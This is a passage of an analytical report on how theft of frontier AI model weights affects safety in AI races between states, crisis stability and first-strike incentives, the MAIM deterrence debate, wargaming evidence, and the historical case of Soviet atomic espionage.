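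A team with a capability of 1.5 that knows only its own capability can tell that it will probably win, and it chooses a safety level of 0.75. If it learns that its rival is at 1.4, it lowers its safety level to 0.1. If it learns that its rival is at 0.5, it can take every precaution. On average, learning that a rival is weak raises safety less than learning that a rival is close lowers it.

The result reverses when enmity is low and capability matters little. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk falls from 78% when each team knows only its own capability to 67% when both know everything.

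Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In the original model the team with the higher score always wins. In theirs, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*kᵢ* − *kⱼ*))),

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, the e here is the base of natural logarithms, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A small advantage in *k* settles a highly decisive race but barely matters in one with low decisiveness.

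In the model, for one set of values with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when *m*, which measures how decisive an advantage is, exceeds about 6. At that level, an advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer, because a state that learns it is far behind competes less hard, and a close race gives neither side much reason to cut corners on safety.

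They expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was still decades away. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, the race now looks closer to the more dangerous kind.

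Emery-Xu and colleagues connect their public case to a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep, though they leave modeling the spying to future work. A secret theft differs from that case because it informs only the thief, not both states. A laggard might ease off if it learned that the gap was hopeless, but one that has copied the leader's model has already closed much of the gap. Theft therefore tends to produce the most dangerous combination in these models, a close race that at least one side knows is close.

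Other recent work finds that information about rivals can help firms hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge. In an equilibrium called pacing, the leader gets some distance ahead and then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring leaves each waiting for the other to stop first.

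The disagreement comes from how often the players choose. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so they can also use it to detect and respond to cheating. Secret theft does little to help the leader do this.

### A smaller prize

The analysis so far has held the prize for winning fixed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents a model in which the size of the prize decides the outcome. Two identical countries choose at the same time between careful and accelerated development, and exactly one will build AGI. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer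 a loss *c*, which stands for catastrophic risk.

When its rival is careful, a country gains from accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The race is then a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. For example, with invented figures of *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.2 and *c* = 15, accelerating gains a country 24 and loses it 15, so both accelerate.

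If both countries expect the loser to steal the finished AI, the winner's advantage shrinks, say to an *A* of 90 and a *B* of 60. A country then gains only 9 by accelerating, which is less than it loses by doing so, and careful development by both becomes stable. This arms-race stability is limited. Neither country has a reason to accelerate first, but if one does, the other should still follow, because being first is still worth more than being second. Theft would remove the reason to follow only if coming second became more profitable than winning, for instance because copying AGI was much cheaper than building it. Abraham and colleagues mention a second-mover advantage as an extension that would change the game.

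They also consider countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. With the original figures and a 10% chance of AGI per round, a country stays careful if caution gives it at least 1 point more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50% chance, the difference must be at least 9 points. Theft of intermediate models makes restraint slightly easier to sustain, since a country that accelerates has to share its gains along the way. But the threat of punishment deters cheating only if each side can detect cheating, and a thief's progress is hard to see.

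In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Destabilizing "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation.

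If rivals could steal the design of a wonder weapon, its inventor's advantage would be shorter, which should weaken one of these pressures. But the theft would itself be proliferation. Although in Root's terms it could bring the two countries closer to cooperating, it would do so by making both of them less safe.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modelling leakage. In its model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory would ruin them all. In the baseline, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would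 lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

If a head start counts for half as much in winning the prize, the racing laboratories take about 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately, they slow to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead and each one's research raises the danger for all.

Theft only partly resembles publication, because it comes with a delay, which restores part of the contest, and runs in one direction, so the laggard can still hope to get ahead with its own discoveries. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals. The baseline speed and risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest to reproduce that speed. The percentages are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

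In Gan's model, when there are only two equal competitors and one slows down a little, the other slows down too. By the same logic, each speeds up when the other does. The two can therefore push each other to a speed neither wanted, though if a leader slows down, its rival also slows somewhat.

### The laggard's care

Once a theft succeeds, both states have the model, so both can cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, safety levels can fall by up to 45% when neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9.

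Catching up may nonetheless make a laggard more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states repeatedly choose between deploying a risky technology and waiting until they understand it better. A hostile laggard that is fairly close behind already deploys a risky version, because that is its only chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. But a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, deploys a risky version only if it catches up, so a theft that closed the gap would increase the risk.

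China's published models are a few months behind the best American ones, and relations are poor, so the second description may fit better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move. How people play a game is weak evidence of how governments behave, but the result counts against the idea that whoever is behind usually gives up or waits.

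### What decides the sum

Expected theft makes the leader less careful by shrinking its lead, but it also shrinks the prize, which makes both sides more careful. In Armstrong's formula, the leader's level of safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between the sides. A smaller prize lowers *e*, so expected theft makes the leader more careful only if it reduces *e* by a larger proportion than it reduces Δ.

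Suppose a monopoly on the finished AI is worth 1, losing to a monopolist is worth 0, and each side gets 0.5 if both have the AI. If the loser has a 50% chance of copying it, winning is worth 0.75 and losing 0.25, so enmity falls from 1 to about 0.67. If earlier thefts have cut the lead from 12 months to 3, the leader's safety level is 0.25/0.67, or about 0.38, compared with 0.25 if the finished AI couldn't be copied and 1 before any thefts. The chance of copying the finished AI would have to be about 86% for the lower enmity to fully offset the smaller lead.

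Theft of a current model shrinks the leader's lead, but the prize for winning shrinks only if the leader expects its final model to be stolen. A leader that guards its final model more closely than its earlier ones may therefore expect to lose its lead along the way and still keep the whole prize, which is the worst combination for safety.

In the RAND prisoner's dilemma and Gan's model, theft appears to calm the competition partly because the competitors start level. Neither has a lead to lose, so the main effect of theft is to make the prize smaller. Armstrong's model starts with a gap, as the real competition does, so it is a better guide to how the current leader would respond, though it treats time crudely. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, rivals that draw level while AI is only slightly ahead of safety knowledge both pause, and they race only if AI is further ahead. An early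 theft could therefore lead both rivals to pause, where a late one would lead them to race.

Knowing about a rival tends to make each side less careful if one hurried decision could settle the race, and more careful if both sides can watch each other and respond. Theft usually happens in secret, so the first effect seems more likely.

### Whether leaders have spent their leads on safety

A large lead protects nobody if the leader uses it to go faster. The best recent test came on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the paragraph about the delay in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the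 model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of that lead over China.

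The effect on capability may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's delay of a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so most of the work that leads to later models continued.

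Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

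Still, the delay counts against the simplest version of the claim that fear of theft makes leaders hurry, because Anthropic gave the security of its weights as a main reason to slow down. But this was one decision by one company whose chief executive had been calling for slower progress since September, so it is weak evidence of what a frightened government would do. The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging case. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, when the Americans had less reason to hurry.

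How much a thinner lead matters also depends on how long safety precautions take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead would allow. If full precautions take five years, Armstrong's formula gives bitter rivals a safety level of 0.2 with a 12-month lead and 0.05 with a 3-month lead. In that case, theft makes a terrible risk somewhat worse, and only an agreement between the rivals could make it small. If precautions take two months, either lead is enough. Theft does the most harm between these two cases, when the lead would have been just long enough without it.

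When Armstrong's model includes several teams, the leader's care depends only on its gap to the second-place team. For an American company, that team is usually another American company. If OpenAI was two months behind Anthropic all along, a theft that cut Anthropic's lead over China from nine months to four would leave Anthropic's safety margin unchanged. But if Washington imposed a common pace on American companies, the lead over China would limit how slow that pace could be, and every theft would shorten the time the government could give the companies.

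## Behaviour in a crisis and the advantage of moving first

In the models of racing, governments have months or years to decide how careful to be, but in a military confrontation they may have only hours. Suppose American and Chinese warships are facing each other near Taiwan when Washington discovers that China copied the best American model three weeks ago. Until then, both governments wanted the standoff to end quietly, and neither was considering a preventive war over AI. Even so, after the discovery either might attack because it thinks the other is about to.

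### Reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how this fear can grow even if neither side wants to fight. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other will, and each knows the other has the same fear.

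In the table below, two governments each choose between waiting and attacking. Each cell lists the leader's result first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Laggard waits | Laggard attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Leader attacks** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

If each side expects the other to wait, both wait, because waiting then yields 10 and attacking yields 6. If each expects an attack, both attack, because attacking then yields 4 and waiting yields 0. Their aims are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

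Let *r* be the chance, in a government's own estimate, that its rival will attack. The government does better to attack when

*r* > (*P* − *F*) / [(*P* − *F*) + (*B* − *S*)],

where *P* is its result if both wait, *F* if it attacks a waiting rival, *S* if its rival attacks while it waits, and *B* if both attack. With the numbers in the table, it attacks if it thinks an attack is more than 50% likely. If a surprise attack were worth 9 instead of 6, anything above 20% would be enough. A secure second strike has the opposite effect. If retaliation cut the value of a surprise attack to 1 and of a mutual attack to 0.5, a government would attack only if it was about 95% sure that its rival was going to.

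Small doubts can also reinforce each other. Suppose neither government knows what a surprise attack is worth to the other, and each thinks any value from 1 to 11 is equally likely. There is then a 10% chance that the rival values surprise at more than 10 and would attack even if it felt safe. Facing that risk, a government that values surprise at more than about 9.6 would attack out of fear. Each side can work this out about the other, so the risk rises to 14%, then to 17%, and settles at 20%, double the original risk. If being caught unprepared were worth −1 instead of 0, the risk would keep rising until both sides attacked.

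In the prisoner's dilemma that Root uses to model the race to AGI, sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does. In Schelling's game, most governments would attack only out of fear, so reassurance can prevent an attack. A phone call or an order to move warships further apart may be enough if the other side believes it.

### What would reward moving first

A government that relies on AI to defend its networks or plan its operations needs working data centres throughout a war, which gives its rival a reason to disable them at the start. The side with fewer data centres has more to fear, because a country with two large sites would lose half its computing power if one were disabled, while a country with ten would lose only a tenth. A laggard that has just stolen a model might therefore fear an early attack more than its rival does, since it now has a model worth protecting and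 few places to run it.

Cyber weapons could make surprise even more valuable. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND warned the Senate in March 2025 about a "splendid first cyber strike", which would disable the victim's ability to retaliate in kind.

Nothing like this has happened yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) attributes this to the trouble attackers have had predicting what their operations would do, working around complicated secrecy rules, and assembling enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts, and a stolen model would ease it for the thief as well. But military leaders who still can't predict whether a cyberattack will work have less reason to rely on one in a crisis.

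Cyber weapons are also hard to use as a deterrent. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that a state can test a missile in public to show its strength, but a state that reveals a cyber weapon invites its rival to fix the flaw the weapon depends on. Even if the weapon stays secret, the rival may find the flaw by itself. A leader that learns of a theft has to assume that the stolen model will soon help the laggard find such flaws, so if it ever intends to use its cyber weapons, it has to do so quickly.

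Cyber conflict has escalated less in practice than this suggests. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists surprise and a likely role in first strikes among the characteristics of cyber conflict, but notes that such conflict has so far escalated only within cyberspace. This is somewhat reassuring, but those incidents took place before AI could supply skilled attackers in large numbers.

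The leader might also rush to deploy its newest model before the stolen copy is running. If the laggard needed three weeks to set up its copy, the leader could have three weeks' sole use of the model by connecting it to its military networks at once, but only if it skipped the tests it had planned. Beijing might not be able to tell this deployment from preparations for an attack. An incompletely tested model might also misread a radar track or block the wrong network during the crisis.

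The theft itself is easy to misread. According to Booth and Reddie, a state that finds an intruder in its networks often can't tell whether the intruder is spying, preparing for a later operation, sending a warning or about to attack. In peacetime, investigators can spend months finding out. During a standoff, the American president might hear only that Chinese hackers had been inside the country's most important AI laboratory for three weeks and might have left something behind. If Washington then disconnected military networks and moved its AI systems to protected sites, Beijing could mistake these precautions for the last steps before an attack.

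### When both sides hold the same model

Delaney argues that one state's power to subjugate another with AI depends on the gap between their capabilities, so the United States would be unlikely to subjugate China if their capabilities were nearly equal. If both states have the same model, they should therefore fear domination less. Their fear of a surprise attack could rise or fall, because each side can use the model to look for weaknesses in the other's networks and in its own.

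Suppose the model can find 100 serious flaws in each country's networks. The leader has had the model for a month and has already fixed 40 of its own. The laggard can't find any flaws without a copy of the model.

| Moment | Flaws the leader can exploit | Flaws the laggard can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 100 | 0 |
| Just after the theft | 100 | 60 |
| After each has fixed 90 | 10 | 10 |

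Before the theft, the leader may be tempted to attack but has little reason to fear a cyberattack from the laggard. Reciprocal fear is greatest just after the theft, when each side can do the other serious harm but will lose that ability as the other makes repairs. Once both sides have fixed most of their flaws, neither gains much from a surprise attack, and the leader has less reason to attack than before the theft.

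The timing of a theft therefore matters a great deal. Both countries might have finished most of their repairs if it happened two years before the standoff near Taiwan, but they would have barely started if it happened three weeks before. Some repairs also take much longer than others, and a country may need years to replace old equipment in its ports and power stations. The ten remaining flaws could still matter more than the ninety each side has fixed if one is in a network the armed forces can't do without.

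A leader can test its networks with the same model that the thief has, but it has less reason to hurry if it doesn't know about the theft. In the earlier bargaining example, the safest theft was one that succeeded unnoticed, because it alarmed nobody. In cyber conflict, however, an unnoticed theft leaves the flaws in the victim's networks unfixed for longer.

Even with the same weights, the two sides have different advantages in a crisis. The leader can run more copies, so it can search more networks and finish its own repairs sooner. The laggard can study the stolen weights to find situations where the model makes mistakes. If American forces relied on that model to sort warnings of attack, their commanders would have to consider whether Beijing had learned how to mislead it. They might switch it off, which would reduce the danger of deception but leave them slower and less well informed.

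The temptation to deploy early is the easiest of these to remove. Once a rival is running the stolen copy, the leader no longer has exclusive use of the model, so it can return to testing.

### What exercises have found

No government has yet faced a crisis over a stolen frontier model, but current and former officials, academics and other experts have role-played related crises. In RAND's Day After AGI series, run on a platform called Infinite Potential, participants play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president. They recommend a response to a development in frontier AI.

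*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support. Participants had to judge whether these technical claims were true and how much time they had to act.

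Participants' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They also more seriously considered helping American AI in ways that could make a crisis with China less stable. Participants who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Many participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

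The scenario did not involve stolen weights, but expected theft is directly relevant to that last question. Participants who expected China to copy American AGI within months would presumably have seen less advantage to protect. They might also have wanted to use that advantage sooner. We can't tell from the exercise which effect would have been larger, because nobody varied the chance of theft between runs.

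Participants in Cyber Surprise, a later scenario that RAND published in March 2026, reportedly favoured acquiring or disrupting the adversary's model. If so, Americans facing a dangerous foreign model chose the same options that strategists usually expect from China. The two options conflict, because sabotage may reveal the access that spies need to copy the model.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader picture of AI races, based on an older set of games. It draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act out possible futures of AI. The game's three senior facilitators reported that races were destabilizing, that avoiding catastrophe depended on international cooperation, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of governments. Because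 these are recollections of many different sessions, they are useful for finding possible problems but are poor evidence of how often those problems would occur.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game session in Paris whose 12 players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told them that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. Blocking exports might well have that effect, but the players learned it from the moderator, so the session is evidence of what the game's designers believed about Taiwan, not of what Beijing would do.

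Players in all such exercises know that nobody will die, so they may be bolder or more cautious than real officials would be in a crisis. Americans often play the Chinese side, and sometimes nobody does. A small number of runs also leaves the rate of attack uncertain, even if the players behave exactly as real officials would. If nobody launches an attack in any of six runs, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level.

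Booth and Reddie have tried to deal with some of this. In their game, Tantalus, players first choose an action and then hear any threats the other players have made. A player may change the planned action if a threat bears on it. The researchers can see when a player drops a planned attack, which they could almost never observe in real politics. They have collected data from 394 games and 1,090 players. They caution that people may behave differently in a game than in government, but their design lets researchers compare groups of players. For example, researchers could tell half the players, after everyone had chosen an action, that a rival had just copied their AI model, and then count how many players in each half switched to an attack.

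Exercises can also be useful without predicting anything. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) urges the American government to prepare plans for contingencies such as a loss of control over AI or a sudden Chinese lead. Those plans should also cover the discovery of a theft during a confrontation. Officials who had already worked out in an exercise how to investigate the theft and what to tell Beijing would have less need to bypass their procedures in a real crisis.

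### RAND's criticism of MAIM

MAIM works only if rivals can disrupt each other's AI projects, and that same vulnerability rewards a first strike. Soon after the proposal appeared, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that each side would watch the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, and warned that the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

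Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Either country's intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to attack. A state that expected to reach superintelligence before anyone could strike would also have reason to hurry, since superintelligence would let it prevent the attack.

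The RAND researchers also objected that a state may have little incentive to give in to the threat. If it gives in, it has to stop its AI programme, and if it ignores the threat, it may lose the programme to sabotage. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well keep going.

Mazarr also thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of why mutual assured destruction kept the peace. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the threat of striking first permanent. In the payoff table, a secure second strike reduces the value of a surprise attack, but MAIM does not.

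Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison applies the wrong standard. They say MAIM, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, needs no secure second strike, and that it only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something they can verify. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of sabotage threats as unilateral and coercive. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the one coercing others, and its rivals are defending themselves.

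They answer the objection about incentives by arguing that threats can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might also choose safer methods if its rivals tied their threats to especially risky ones. They give a fairly definite example of a line that a state should not cross, which is having a huge fleet of AIs design the next generation without human involvement.

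They don't think a state needs to destroy every data centre either. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. This is a good answer to Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets if the purpose is to delay a training project. It is less helpful in a crisis already under way, when a government wants to stop the models its rival is running now, because blocking future chip supplies won't stop those models.

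Mazarr bases his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. He would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while Washington improved its intelligence on Chinese AI and kept investing enough to avoid falling far behind. The main element of his proposal is resilience, which includes dispersing, hiding and defending AI infrastructure.

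Mazarr accepts that beliefs will matter at least as much as the facts, and that crossing a single dramatic threshold could change how both governments behave. A promise not to attack would be least reliable at that point. Hendrycks and Khoja start by assuming such a leap, so much of their disagreement with Mazarr is about how suddenly AI will advance.

Low-level sabotage might not bring stability even if it avoided war. Snyder (2026) argues in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* that strategies of disrupting cyber adversaries may harm them but are unlikely to bring lasting stability. An American campaign against servers running a stolen model would probably have the same limits. China could move the copy elsewhere, and each intrusion would give Beijing another reason to expect something worse.

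Data centres would be tempting targets with or without MAIM, so doctrine matters most for how governments protect them. MAIM's supporters advise against hardening AI projects to the point where rivals can't disrupt them, while Mazarr advises dispersing and protecting them. Hardening may alarm a laggard before a crisis if it expects to lose its last chance to interfere, but during a crisis it makes both sides safer because neither can gain as much by striking first. If dispersal cut the value of a surprise attack from 9 to 6 in the payoff table, a frightened government would wait to strike until it thought its rival was 50% likely to attack, instead of 20%. But the work takes years, so a government that wants protected data centres in a crisis has to build them beforehand, while its rival is still calm enough to tolerate the construction.

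## Atomic espionage and the end of the American nuclear monopoly

Soviet espionage against the first atomic bomb is probably the closest historical case to a rival stealing a frontier model. The United States built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, a wartime programme with Britain and Canada, and tested it in July 1945. The Soviet Union, which had several agents inside the project, tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly after just over four years.

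### What the spies took

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way to separate the kind of uranium used in bombs. That August he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He gave Moscow extensive data on both gaseous diffusion and bomb design, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

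David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive charges and a diagram of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a young physicist there, passed on information about implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

Congress's published account of the damage left out two of the four Los Alamos spies now known. The Joint Committee did not list Hall among the people known to have betrayed atomic secrets. American codebreakers had found him in Soviet cables, but the government never prosecuted him, and the public learned of him only in the 1990s. The fourth spy, Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

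In October 1945 Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet bomb project, received a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The first Soviet bomb followed that design, though probably not in every detail. Its chief designer, Yulii Khariton, told the historian David Holloway that he and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). The Soviets designed their later bombs themselves, according to the foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*.

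The Soviet Union did not always make good use of what it stole. In October 1941 it obtained a British report showing that a bomb was feasible, but did nothing with it because German armies were advancing on Moscow and Beria suspected a trap. Later, Kurchatov had to hide the source of his information, so Soviet scientists redid much of the work that spies had already supplied. Someone who steals an AI model has less reason than Beria had to suspect a trap, because they can run the model to see what it can do.

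Some of the stolen ideas were also wrong. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets American ideas about the hydrogen bomb from 1946, when Los Alamos had no workable design. Soviet leaders gave this material to one group of physicists and withheld it from another, which included Andrei Sakharov. The first Soviet hydrogen device, tested in August 1953, used Sakharov's own idea.

### How much time the theft saved

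The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union 18 months or more. It had no access to Soviet records and argued partly from American experience, estimating that the Manhattan Project would have been 18 months further along if it had started with what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported Holloway's view that espionage had saved "months or even years". In 2018 Holloway still thought the intelligence was very significant, but said that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without it, though more slowly.

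If espionage saved the Soviet Union 18 months, its first test would otherwise have come in about February 1951. The American monopoly would then have lasted five and a half years, so theft shortened it by just over a quarter.

A more exact figure is hard to reach because a bomb needs both a design and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. The earliest possible test is therefore

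max(date the design is ready, date the material is ready).

If Soviet reactors would have made enough plutonium by mid-1949 with or without spies, the time saved by the stolen drawings depends on when Soviet physicists could have finished a design alone. The drawings did not bring the test forward if the physicists could have finished by the start of 1949, but saved about 18 months if they would have needed until early 1951.

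There is good evidence that obtaining material was the slower part. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* lists the uranium shortage and ruined industry among the main things that held the Soviet project back. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

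The spies helped the Soviets less with uranium separation than the Joint Committee supposed. It thought Fuchs had spared them many costly false starts, because the Americans had built plants for three separation methods before finding that gaseous diffusion was by far the best. But Holloway says the Soviet Union pursued every method anyway, and it had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Fuchs may have saved the Soviets more time by warning them about plutonium. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which would make the simplest kind of bomb go off too early and fizzle. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so they had not discovered this themselves. Los Alamos discovered the problem in 1944 and then needed about a year to make implosion work. Without the warning, the Soviets might have lost about as much time once they found the problem in plutonium from their own reactors.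 An estimate of one or two years saved seems reasonable, but the saving could have been much smaller.

### Forecasts that left out the spies

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build its first bomb ranged from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that the Soviets would need five years. In 1948 Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, expected the Soviet Union to be without a bomb "for a long time to come".

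Official American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as analysts studied the question. In October 1946, intelligence analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. It repeated this estimate in a report dated 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

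Much of the error came from confidence in controls on uranium and equipment. Groves's organisation had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, and the United States and its allies restricted exports of machinery that could help process it. Analysts assumed that these controls had held back the Soviet programme.

The analysts had evidence to the contrary. From early 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. But the analysts decided that the Soviets could not have that much uranium, because pre-war geological surveys had found too little in the ground.

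They also made no allowance for theft. Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project was secret, so most forecasters didn't know about it. Groves knew the most, but according to Gordin he seems not to have considered it either. People with more access to secret information generally gave later and less accurate dates.

A government trying to estimate its lead in AI could repeat both mistakes. It might trust its chip controls too much, and its forecasters might not be cleared to see what counterintelligence officers know about stolen models. It would then underestimate its rivals, whereas the American estimates behind the bomber and missile gaps overstated Soviet forces.

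### Why the monopoly did not lead to war

The commitment problem gave the United States a motive to attack while it alone had the bomb. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who saw a case for preventive war against Stalin's Soviet Union.

Part of the American military agreed. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, which included several senior officers, urged the country to revise its idea of aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy inflicted significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider the change and sent him the report with those paragraphs in brackets, acknowledging that the decision was political and his to make.

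Truman rejected preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile thinks the American ideal of never striking first helped keep preventive war from becoming official policy.

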